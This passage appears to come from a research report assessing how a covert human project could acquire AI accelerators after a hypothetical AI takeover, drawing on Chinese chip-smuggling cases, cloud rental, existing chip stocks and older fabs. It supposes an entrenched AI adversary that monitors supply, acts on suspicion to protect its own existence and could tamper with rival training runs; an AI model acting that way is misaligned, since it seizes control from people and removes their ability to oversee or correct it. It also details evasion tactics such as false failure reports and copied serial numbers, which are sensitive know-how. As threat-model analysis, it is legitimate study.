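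Sellers had a financial reason not to check buyers too closely, since a server maker earns as much from a false buyer as from a real one until someone finds out. Super Micro had faced trouble over export controls before the current case, according to Fortune (2026). Its shareholders have sued it for allegedly hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly questioned whether Nvidia made a serious effort to check its customers. Neither the lawsuit nor Bessent's question shows that the companies knew about diversion, but both stood to lose a lot of revenue by refusing large orders.

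Human resellers would have the same motive in the easier case, and the project could offer them a high price. In the main case, the seller would be the adversary, which would lose more from a rival AI than it could gain from any sale, so the project could tempt only the staff. It might have an advantage over ordinary smugglers here, since some people would take risks for it out of conviction.

The last condition is a government that tolerates the buyers. Selling smuggled accelerators is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, so a chip is fairly safe once it crosses the border. Sellers can advertise online, and universities can name restricted chips in their contracts. Singapore prosecutes fraud under its own laws but does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. To close such gaps, the United States in November 2026 asked companies that run data centres in Brazil and four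 Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore, to get a licence for any advanced chips they export, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

A covert project would have no such refuge unless some government had remained independent of the adversary. This may be the most important difference from the Chinese trade, and it applies in both cases. Chinese buyers have to hide chips only in transit, so they can keep using them even if investigators expose the scheme a year later. The project would have to hide its chips for as long as it used them, so an investigation that came too late to stop a delivery could still stop a training run.

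### Would a well-run system still leak?

Even a very good system for selling accelerators to a large economy would very likely lose some, because it has to deal with returns, bankruptcies, fires and clerical errors. A few missing chips among millions would be normal, and the project might need fewer than one in a thousand. The forecast by Grunewald and Aird also shows how badly capable analysts can underestimate buyers with money and patience.

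Investigators were slow to detect past schemes, arguably mainly because nobody had combined the relevant records. Customs data showed how many chips Megaspeed imported, Nvidia had a count of the servers on site, and company filings showed how quickly the business had grown. Anyone with all three could have noticed that 50,000 of the imported chips were missing from Nvidia's count. A company with virtually no assets and $50 million in foreign transfers would also stand out to anyone who could see both its bank account and its orders. C4ADS found suspicious sales using only public and commercial records.

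Researchers have been proposing such a combined system for years. Grunewald and Aird, like Shavit, recommended a chip registry in 2023, and in June 2025 CNAS was still urging BIS to require notice of exports and changes of ownership. An entrenched AI that controlled distribution would have this registry from the start and could use it without anyone's permission.

Missing information explains only part of the delay, though. US officials had asked for Megaspeed's sales records and visited the company by June 2025, but they took another 17 months to blacklist it. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had held off blacklisting more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An entrenched AI would have less need for diplomacy and could cut off a buyer on suspicion alone. Acting on every suspicion would also disrupt honest companies, but the AI might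 accept that if it thought a rival AI could threaten its existence.

Combined records would be less useful if the original entries were false. In the Super Micro case, the documents named a buyer, an address and a purpose, and the warehouse appeared to contain the right number of servers. Only testing those machines or finding the real ones would have exposed the fraud. An adversary relying on records would therefore need its own way to check the hardware.

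Dividing the purchases into smaller lots would not necessarily solve the project's problem. If it made n purchases, and each had an independent chance p of exposure, then

chance that none is exposed = (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 500 purchases of 20 chips each, the project would have a 61% chance of escaping notice if p is 0.1%, but less than a 1% chance if p is 1%. Fewer, larger purchases would give it fewer chances of being caught, but each would attract more attention. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. In practice the purchases would not be independent, because an adversary that found one could look for others linked to the same money, people or addresses.

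The Chinese evidence suggests that, in the easier case, a covert project would have a reasonable chance of obtaining thousands of new accelerators if the adversary still sells many to people and the project can pay a high price. In the main case, the conditions that made large-scale smuggling possible mostly disappear. A few dozen or a few hundred chips might still get through, and perhaps more if the project had help from inside the distribution system. Collecting 10,000 would probably require an independent government to shelter the buyers.

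### Renting computing time

The project could rent accelerators from a cloud company instead of buying them. Chinese companies already do this with chips they are not allowed to import. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Megaspeed legally provided Alibaba with computing power from servers in Malaysia. US rules generally permit such rentals, with restrictions on the customer and the purpose. Epoch AI did not count these rentals as smuggling, so its total understates the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies.

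The US House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) recommends closing this route by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The act would let BIS restrict access to cloud computing the way it restricts exports.

Renting would be convenient for a covert project. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the prices used earlier for Chinese developers, 10,000 H100s would cost $130 million to $260 million for a year, about half the cost of buying them from a manufacturer or on the Chinese grey market. The project would also not have to hide shipments or provide its own building, cooling or electricity supply.

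But the cloud company that owns the machines would learn a lot about the work. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can measure the chips' power consumption and the traffic between them. Thousands of accelerators exchanging data at regular intervals for months would look like a large training run, even if the company never read the data.

The company could usually read the data as well, because it controls the computers that run the customer's software. Encrypting files in storage does not prevent this, since the machine must decrypt them to use them. Some accelerators, including the H100, offer a mode called confidential computing, which is meant to hide a customer's data from the machine's operator. This protection relies on the chipmaker's keys and firmware, so an adversary that controlled the chipmaker could defeat it.

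Being discovered on a rented machine could also be worse for the project than losing a shipment. The adversary could copy the unfinished rival model and study its weaknesses. It could also let the training continue while altering the data or the weights, and the project might rely on the result without knowing about the tampering.

In the easier and main cases, people would still own many existing data centres, and a sympathetic owner could rent to the project without reporting it. The adversary could respond by supplying new chips only to cloud companies that identify their customers and share their usage records. Companies that refused would fall behind their competitors as their hardware aged. In the harder case, where the adversary also controls installed chips, it would in effect control every cloud company. The project could then rent only for small jobs that resemble ordinary commercial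 work and contain nothing it needs to keep secret, such as testing a published training method on public data.

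## Accelerators already in the world

A covert project that can't get new chips past the adversary could turn to chips that people already own. Those made before the takeover also have the most trustworthy circuits. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a project that wanted 10,000 would need about one in 2,000 of them.

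The table adds up the quarterly estimates for 2022 to late 2025 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The Amazon row instead uses the company's later statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. H100-equivalents (H100e) are based on 8-bit speed.

| Accelerators | Chips sold (millions) | H100e (millions) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
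| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia A800, H800 and H20 (made for China) | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Google TPUs | 5.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These are estimates, and some have been far off. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 2.5 million, almost twice the number Amazon later gave. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million chips of the Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) by October 2025, about 18% more than the estimate from Epoch AI's model.

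The stock has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e. If the whole stock grew 2.5-fold during 2026, in line with recent sales, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year.

More than a third of the chips in the table would be hard for a covert project to use. Google and Amazon run nearly all of their own chips in their own data centres, on boards and networks built for those chips, so a TPU removed from its data centre would be nearly useless. Most Blackwell chips are installed in racks of 72. A project would need only about 55 of these racks to match the 8-bit performance of 10,000 H100s, but the chips in each rack draw 86 kilowatts, and few ordinary buildings could power or cool such a rack.

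H100s and H200s would be more practical. More than 4 million of these chips exist, usually in servers of eight that many companies sell. They also remain useful for advanced work. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used this generation in December 2025. It estimated that an H200 delivers about 70% as much 8-bit training computation per dollar as a B300.

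### Who owns them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An adversary that took over all five would control most of the world's supply. The other 29%, the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s, is spread across many owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a company, but that figure and their total of 20.2 million are almost certainly in H100e. Their figure for China is 1.12 million, which is close to the 1.09 million H100e in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Huawei's chips and the Nvidia models made for China. Counted as chips, those estimates add up to 3.0 million. The newsletter *Weekly* also puts Chinese companies' total at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025. The two units are easy to confuse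 because the world's total was close to 20 million in both.

An owner may be unnamed in these data without hiding anything. Epoch AI groups Chinese companies under one heading, which accounts for the 1.12 million. The other 3.36 million H100e are a remainder, and Epoch AI thinks the most important owners in it are probably "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data centres, enough to run about 600,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the building's equipment. That is nearly a fifth of the remainder. Government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories hold much of the rest.

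Some of the remainder may have been counted twice. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle's name and among the unnamed owners. Correcting the mistake removed around 1 million H100e. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before the correction, the unnamed stock outside China was closer to 2.4 million H100e.

Epoch AI works mostly from public documents, whereas the adversary in the main case could read the sellers' own records. The adversary would have more trouble tracing chips that had changed hands since the first sale. These include the estimated 660,000 H100e smuggled into China, which Epoch AI presumably counted in the unnamed remainder before giving them a separate category.

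A well-known company could also hide chips. The ownership data list chips by company, not by building, and 10,000 H100e is less than 0.1% of what the five largest owners hold. A few sympathetic managers could perhaps set aside that many as an internal research project, as long as the adversary didn't inspect the company's machines.

### Gaming cards, university clusters and retired chips

People buy tens of millions of gaming graphics cards each year. Some AI developers use them, but Epoch AI does not count them as accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, does 16-bit calculations at about a sixth of the H100's speed. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for a standard H100, and reads from that memory less than a third as fast.

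The small memory is a serious problem in training, because the chips must hold more than the model's weights. With a common method,

training memory ≈ 16 bytes × number of weights,

which covers the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages that the method keeps. A model with 100 billion weights needs 1.6 terabytes, or 20 H100s' worth. It would take 67 gaming cards, and more once the intermediate results of each calculation are included. The RTX 4090 also lacks Nvidia's fast link between chips, so the cards would have to exchange data over a connection about 14 times slower than the H100's. Gaming cards would be more useful for work that fits on one card or a few, such as small experiments or generating training data with a small model.

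University clusters often have the right hardware. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, joined by a fast network. But few universities own anything that large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific computing, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. A long training run would also be hard to hide on a university machine, because the owners publish the specifications, hundreds of researchers share the time, and the scheduling software logs who ran what. A project could manage it only if the administrators helped to disguise the run.

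Retired accelerators are easier to buy discreetly, but a chip sold on its own has lost the server board that connected it to seven others. It may also have a hidden fault or altered firmware. The A100 cannot do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that speeds up newer chips, and the V100 also lacks the 16-bit format that most developers now use for training.

Old chips and gaming cards also need far more electricity for the same work. The next table shows what it takes to match 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The last column doubles the chips' rated power to account for everything else in a data centre that uses electricity, following a rule of thumb from Epoch AI.

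| Chip | Number needed | Power of the chips (MW) | Power of the site (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 79,000 | 24 | 47 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 32,000 | 13 | 25 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card (2022) | 60,000 | 27 | 54 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 10,000 | 7 | 14 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4,400 | 5 | 11 |

All of these exceed 10 megawatts, the level above which satellites reliably reveal a data centre. A project with H100s could stay below that level by splitting them between two sites. With A100s it would need at least three sites, and with gaming cards at least six, though it would need many more to leave a margin. Each extra site makes training less efficient and increases the number of people who know about the project.

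### How long accelerators last

Companies stop using chips for their most demanding work long before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found that, for leading chips from the V100 onwards, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. For its sales estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips typically last three to six years, though it says their exact lifespan is controversial.

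Company accounts don't establish how long accelerators can keep working. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These figures forecast when replacing a server will be worth the money, which depends on what newer chips can do. A covert project that couldn't buy newer chips would keep its old ones running for as long as they worked.

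Rising relative energy cost is one reason companies replace working chips. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years, so a five-year-old chip uses

2^(5 ÷ 2.7) ≈ 3.6 times

as much electricity per operation as a new one. The project could afford this. At 14 megawatts, 10,000 H100s would use about 123 gigawatt-hours a year, which costs $12 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips themselves would cost at least $250 million at the manufacturer's price. The larger problem is that someone has to supply the electricity without the adversary noticing.

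Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives some of the best public data on failures in a large cluster. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times. Meta blamed 148 interruptions on faulty accelerators and another 72 on their high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%.

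That is probably too high for permanent losses, since technicians can often return a faulty chip to service after a reset or repair. But 54 days of data can't show whether failures become more common after several years of heavy use. An annual loss of 5% is a reasonable guess for a more favourable case.

Suppose a project starts with 100,000 chips and can't replace any. If a fraction f fails each year, then after t years

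working chips = 100,000 × (1 − f)ᵗ.

Of 100,000 accelerators, about 77,000 would remain after five years if 5% failed each year, and about 62,000 if 9% did. The proportion of computation lost over the whole period would be smaller, because most chips work for several years before they fail. Without any failures, the stock would provide 500,000 chip-years in five years, compared with about 440,000 at the lower failure rate and 400,000 at the higher one.

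Failed chips would also be spread across many servers. If 5% of chips fail each year, each chip has a 77% chance of lasting five years. If failures are independent, the chance that all eight chips in a server last that long is about 13%. At a 9% failure rate, it is only 2%. Technicians could replace failed chips with working ones from other servers, then use the emptied servers for spare parts. They could buy fans, power supplies and ordinary cables anywhere, but the boards and switches that link Nvidia's chips come from Nvidia. A project planning to run for years should therefore collect extra servers, even broken ones, while they can still be bought.

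Software support usually ends before the hardware fails. Nvidia dropped support for the V100 in a 2025 version of CUDA, its main programming software, eight years after releasing the chip. Existing programs still run on the old version. A project could keep using that version to train its own models, but it might have to rewrite newer open models and training tools to make them work on its chips.

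### A shrinking stock against a growing one

Chip failures matter much less to an industry that keeps buying. If sales grow at a continuous annual rate r and chips fail at a continuous rate λ, the share of all chips ever sold that have failed settles at

λ ÷ (r + λ).

With sales growing 2.5-fold a year (r ≈ 0.92), most chips are new, so the share that have failed is about 5% or 9% at the two failure rates used above. In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that failures had removed about 7% of the stock's computing power, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. A project with a fixed stock would lose 23% to 38% of its chips within five years at the same two failure rates.

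Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The next table follows a project that starts with 100,000 H100s while the rest of the world has the equivalent of 20 million. It assumes that both lose 5% of their chips a year.

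| World production of accelerators | World stock after five years | Project's share |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 1.9 billion H100e | 1 in 24,000 |
| Stays at 4 million H100e a quarter, roughly the rate in late 2025 | 86 million H100e | 1 in 1,100 |
| Stops | 15 million H100e | 1 in 200 |

Nearly 2 billion H100e would need an enormous amount of electricity, and the adversary might run short of power or memory long before reaching that number, so the first row is not a forecast. But even if production stayed constant, the project's share would fall to less than a fifth of its initial value.

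The adversary's growth does not make 77,000 working chips less useful to a project that only has to reach a fixed level of ability. A project that must compete with the adversary's computing power should act early, because its share of the total is largest at the beginning.

Slower growth would help the project in such a contest, but it could also make the adversary search harder for old chips. An adversary adding millions of better chips each quarter would want an eight-year-old H100 mainly to keep others from having it. One that couldn't expand production would also want the chip for its own work.

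### Buying before a known cut-off

Chinese companies have several times bought chips that they expected the United States to ban. After the first export controls, Nvidia sold them two modified chips, the A800 and the H800, from late 2022 until the US government banned both in October 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 237,000 chips sold, or 155,000 H100e. Sales of the H800 rose from 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, the last full quarter before the ban.

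Sales of Nvidia's next chip for China, the weaker H20, followed a similar course. Estimated quarterly sales grew from 139,000 chips in the first quarter of 2024 to 362,000 a year later. The United States restricted the chip in April 2025, and sales fell to 17,000 by the third quarter. It is hard to tell how much of the earlier growth was stockpiling, since demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Epoch AI also spreads the sales from each of Nvidia's financial quarters evenly over the calendar, which would smooth out a last-minute rush.

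The two Chinese developers whose spending Denain and Wu analysed were still training models on H800s well after the ban, when the chip was well behind Nvidia's best. Stockpiles bought in about a year had therefore supported serious AI development for considerably longer.

Buyers have also stockpiled memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. At the production rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, 150,000 a quarter, the stockpile would last a little under three years, or less if Huawei expanded production or used the memory in other chips. IFP nonetheless describes memory as one of the limits on China's output of AI chips. Stockpiled memory would help a covert project only if the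 project could also obtain processor dies and package them with the memory.

These buyers had public warning that controls were coming, and their purchases were legal at the time. People facing a future takeover might have neither advantage. An AI preparing to take control would have strong reason to hide its intentions, and someone who suspected it might not persuade anyone to spend $250 million on chips as a precaution. A large, sudden private purchase would also leave sales records that the adversary could find.

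A company or university that bought chips for ordinary work would attract less suspicion. It would have a building, an electricity contract and a reason to own the hardware, and the chips would pay for themselves until someone needed them for the project. However, the adversary would know exactly where the chips were.

### What the adversary could do about old chips

In the main case, people still own the installed chips, and the adversary might start by offering to replace them. Owners could trade old accelerators for new ones that use less electricity but stop working without a regular permit. Most businesses would probably accept because the offer would save them money. At the production rate of late 2025, replacing all the chips outside the five largest companies would take four to five months of output.

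The buy-back offer would fail with the people it was meant for. To leave the project fewer than 10,000 H100e out of 20 million, it would have to collect more than 99.95% of the stock. Collecting 99% would still leave 200,000 H100e in private hands. But the adversary could compare the returned chips with its sales records and investigate the owners who had kept theirs, starting with anyone who had turned down a very good price.

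Registration would be cheaper. The adversary could require owners to list their accelerators before it sold them new chips, spare parts or software updates. A project that already had enough chips could stay off the register by doing without these. It could also get chips from registered owners who falsely reported them as dead. With 20 million H100e in use, 1 million to 1.8 million would fail each year at the rates above, so 10,000 false reports would make up at most about 1% of reported failures.

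The adversary could stop most false reports by making owners hand in their dead chips. But it can't electronically confirm a dead chip's identity, so an owner might hand in an unrecorded one with a copied serial number. Owners could also claim that a fire or flood had destroyed their chips, although the adversary could check whether it had happened.

In the harder case, the adversary already controls the installed chips it knows about, so it could seize them or decide what they run. Chips held by the five largest companies, the neoclouds and the universities would be easy to find. That would leave chips missing from every record, mostly ones that had passed through smugglers, informal resellers or bankrupt companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, but a capable AI with access to bank records and electricity meters would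 trace many of them.

If a million H100e were missing from the records, a project needing 10,000 would have to collect 1% of them. The sellers would be hard to find and would mostly have small numbers of chips, and any of them could be working for the adversary. A group that already had a few thousand undeclared accelerators in one place would have a much better chance than one that had to gather them one server at a time.

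Gaming cards would be the hardest to seize, because they are in hundreds of millions of homes and offices. The adversary might not try, because the cards are poorly suited to large training runs. It could watch for bulk purchases and unusual electricity use, and leave other owners alone. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis and call for further research on whether they could be used to break an agreement.

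The adversary would also benefit from waiting. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only at the start, because no more can be added. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips failed. With constant use, half of it would fail within 7 to 14 years at the two failure rates used here. The AI Futures Project expects a state with 500,000 hidden H100e to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so a smaller project with the same goal could lose most of its chips before reaching it.

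## Making accelerators on older process nodes

A hidden stock of accelerators shrinks as chips fail, so a project meant to run for a decade would benefit from a way to make replacements. In the easier and main cases, people still run fabs at 7 nm and coarser nodes. Such fabs have made useful accelerators, including Nvidia's V100 at 12 nm and its A100 at 7 nm.

### What a chip loses on an older node

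An older node fits fewer transistors into the same area. The V100 has 21.1 billion transistors on a die of 815 mm², according to AIwire's *Nvidia’s Mammoth Volta GPU Aims High for AI, HPC* (2017). According to PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100's die is almost the same size but holds 80 billion, 3.8 times as many. Designers can't make up the difference with a bigger die, because about 850 mm² is the practical limit. They have to use more chips, and every extra chip needs its own memory, packaging, power supply and links to the others.

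Older transistors also switch more slowly and use more energy. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives these estimates for the same circuit on different nodes, with 12 nm set to 1.

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Signal delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
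| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The step from 12 nm to 7 nm saves the most area and cost, so a project limited to 7 nm would be much better off than one limited to 12 nm.

In *AI Chips*, a report for the Georgetown centre CSET, Khan and Mann (2020) argued that using older AI chips raised overall costs at least tenfold and made it "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI. CSET's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, counted anything at 16 nm or finer as state of the art, so the V100 would have qualified.

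Most of the extra cost of using an older node came from electricity. In Khan and Mann's model, summarised in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, a large chip cost $238 to fabricate at 5 nm and only $331 at 16/12 nm, because a wafer on the older node was much cheaper ($3,984 against $16,988). Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that the model's prices were too low for old nodes and too high for new ones. Jones's company sells competing cost models, but the objection is consistent with *Defying Moore*, which estimates that a transistor costs nearly twice as much at 12 nm as at 5 nm.

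A covert project could probably afford the electricity to run V100s, but its site would be much harder to hide than one with H100s. A 47-megawatt site with enough V100s to match 10,000 H100s would cost about $41 million a year to power, compared with $12 million for the H100s.

### Accelerators from 28 nm to 5 nm

The next table compares accelerators made on several nodes. The V100's figures come from NVIDIA (2019). NVIDIA advertises twice the H100 speeds given here because its datasheet assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers. A dash means the chip lacks a faster mode at that precision or there is no reliable figure.

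| Accelerator | Node | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 28 nm | — | 92 | 0.034 | 75 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | — | 0.9 | 300 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 624 | 1.5 | 250–400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 7 nm | 752 | — | 3.2 | — |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 5–7 nm class | — | 1,000 | 4.0 | — |
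| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 989 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 700 |

Matching one H100 at 16 bits takes

989 ÷ 125 ≈ 7.9 V100s,

which draw 7.9 × 300 W ≈ 2,400 W, or 3.4 times as much power. Together they have about twice the H100's memory bandwidth, so they could generate text fairly well. Training would suffer more, because the eight chips have to exchange results that a single H100 keeps to itself.

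Google's first TPU falls much further behind in memory than in arithmetic:

8-bit speed: 1,979 ÷ 92 ≈ 22 times slower;
memory bandwidth: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 34 GB/s ≈ 99 times slower.

This TPU could only run models that had already been trained. It multiplied 8-bit integers, whereas developers at the time trained almost everything with floating-point numbers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues found that slow memory limited four of the six programs they tested, and calculated that giving the chip the memory of a graphics card from the same period would have tripled its actual speed (*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, 2017).

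The TPU's main handicap was therefore the cheap, ordinary memory Google had paired it with, not its 28 nm node. *Defying Moore* notes that designers can attach HBM to chips made at 16 nm, so a project using an older fab could use faster memory if it could buy it.

The first accelerator from the American company Groq, made at 14 nm, uses no external memory. It keeps a model's weights in about 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor die. A project using this design would not need to buy HBM, but a model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, would need about 435 of these chips.

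### How much a better design can recover

The TPU also shows how much a specialised design can achieve on a given node. Nvidia's K80, a general-purpose graphics processor, was made at 28 nm too. Each K80 die measured 561 mm² and performed 2.8 trillion floating-point operations per second in Google's servers. The TPU performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of at most about 330 mm². Part of the difference comes from precision, since an 8-bit integer multiplier can be a sixth the area of a 16-bit floating-point one. On Google's programs, the TPU was still 15 to 30 times as fast as the K80 or an ordinary processor.

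A project could not expect another gain like this, because Nvidia has since built specialised circuits for matrix multiplication into its own chips. *Defying Moore* argues that designers can still gain enough to make up for a 12 nm node. Its first step is to estimate how much a finer node helps when some of the work depends on memory, which gets no faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (m ÷ gₘ + a ÷ gₐ + d ÷ g_d).

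Here m, a and d are the shares of the work that memory, arithmetic and other delays limit, and each g is the gain in that kind of work. For language models the article takes shares of 26%, 64% and 10%. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and leaves memory unchanged. If other delays improve 2.6-fold, one of the cases the article considers, the result is

1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

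A 2.9-fold gain is small for three generations of progress, but the figure depends heavily on the share of work limited by memory. If memory limited only 5% of the work and arithmetic the other 95%, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 9. The gain for large training runs probably falls between these figures, since developers work hard to keep arithmetic units busy.

*Defying Moore* then describes a 12 nm accelerator called Galileo. In simulation, the larger version trains models 1.1 times as fast as a 350-watt version of the H100, averaged over a standard set of benchmarks, but it is slower at training BERT, the language model in that set. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The study covers only single chips, not the links between chips that a large training run would need.

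These results come from a simulation rather than measurements of a physical chip. The smaller version of Galileo would perform four times as many 16-bit operations per square millimetre as the V100, on the same node and with less power. Some of this advantage is believable, because the V100 devotes area to scientific calculations that AI doesn't need. But a team making its first accelerator should expect to fall well short of the simulated performance.

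### How many wafers 10,000 H100e would take

A project that wanted 10,000 H100e from V100-class chips would need about 80,000 working dies, converting at 16 bits. By the formula used earlier for the H100, a wafer holds about 60 whole dies of this size. If half of them work, the project needs

80,000 ÷ (60 × 0.5) ≈ 2,700 wafers.

A large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, and at 30,000 a month, this order would use less than three days of its capacity. Even at twice Khan and Mann's price for a 16/12 nm wafer, the wafers would cost about $20 million.

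The number of wafers depends strongly on the yield. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives an example using a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those chips worked, the same process would yield about 35% at 400 mm² and 12% at 800 mm². The 70% is an assumption for illustration, but it shows why large dies suffer most on an immature process.

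| Design | Working dies needed | Yield | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100-class, mature 12 nm process | 80,000 | 50% | 2,700 |
| V100-class, process with many defects | 80,000 | 12% | 11,000 |
| Ascend 950-class, two 400 mm² dies per chip | 40,000 | 35% | 830 |

The last row converts at 8 bits and excludes the smaller dies that connect the chip to the outside. Even 11,000 wafers would be less than two weeks' output for the fab in this example.

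### Memory, packaging and design

Memory would be a tighter limit than wafers. Nvidia's V100 uses HBM2 memory and CoWoS packaging, so it needs the same scarce memory and packaging as newer accelerators. With four stacks on each chip, 80,000 V100s would take 320,000 stacks of HBM, while 10,000 H100s take 50,000. Choosing an older node would multiply the project's demand for HBM, and the adversary could watch all three companies that dominate the HBM market.

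A project designing its own V100-class chip could probably avoid both HBM and advanced packaging, because slower chips can use slower memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, almost twice the V100's, and Epoch AI thinks it gets this from memory similar to the LPDDR found in phones. Nvidia sells a graphics card with the same bandwidth that uses GDDR7, another kind of memory that needs no stacking. The project would still need a lot of ordinary memory, but its orders would be less conspicuous because phones and computers use so much of it.

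Design could take longer than any other step. According to AIwire, several thousand engineers worked on the V100 for several years, at a cost of about $3 billion. No secret group could match that. Google needed far fewer people for its first TPU, which it designed, built and deployed in 15 months. The paper describing it has about 75 authors, but they had Google's resources, and the chip was much simpler than one for training. *Defying Moore* gives 18 months as a typical time from a detailed description of the circuit to a working chip.

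Stealing an existing design would save only some of the work. Engineers rely on data that the fab supplies about its process, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain, so the V100's files would fit only TSMC's custom 12 nm process. A project using another company's fab could reuse the chip's general plan but would have to redo much of the layout and test it again.

Masks would be a smaller problem. One set can print all the wafers in an order, so the mask cost per chip is low. But the mask makers might recognise the design as an accelerator. First designs also often contain mistakes, and fixing one would mean buying new masks and losing months.

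The project would then need boards, switches, drivers and training software for its chip. Software seems to have caused more trouble than the chips themselves for some companies with far greater resources.

### SMIC and Huawei

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes 7 nm-class chips with older DUV lithography machines because US export controls keep EUV machines out of the country. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits each of these patterns into several exposures, each aligned with the ones before it. This technique is called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes more machine time and adds another chance of defects.

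Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser. If SMIC has only DUV machines, Epoch AI expects it to stay at 5 nm-class density or lower until at least the end of the decade.

Yields have also been poor, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, which says that SMIC gave Ascend chips a fairly small share of its capacity because phone chips, with their smaller dies, made better business sense. Huawei has since shrunk its Ascend dies, probably to get more working dies from each wafer. The Ascend 910C had two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm².

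The smaller dies reduced performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that Huawei's 2026 chip is less powerful than its 2025 one. By Epoch AI's conversions, a 910C counts as 0.76 H100e and a 950 as about 0.5, though the 950, unlike the 910C, can work directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers.

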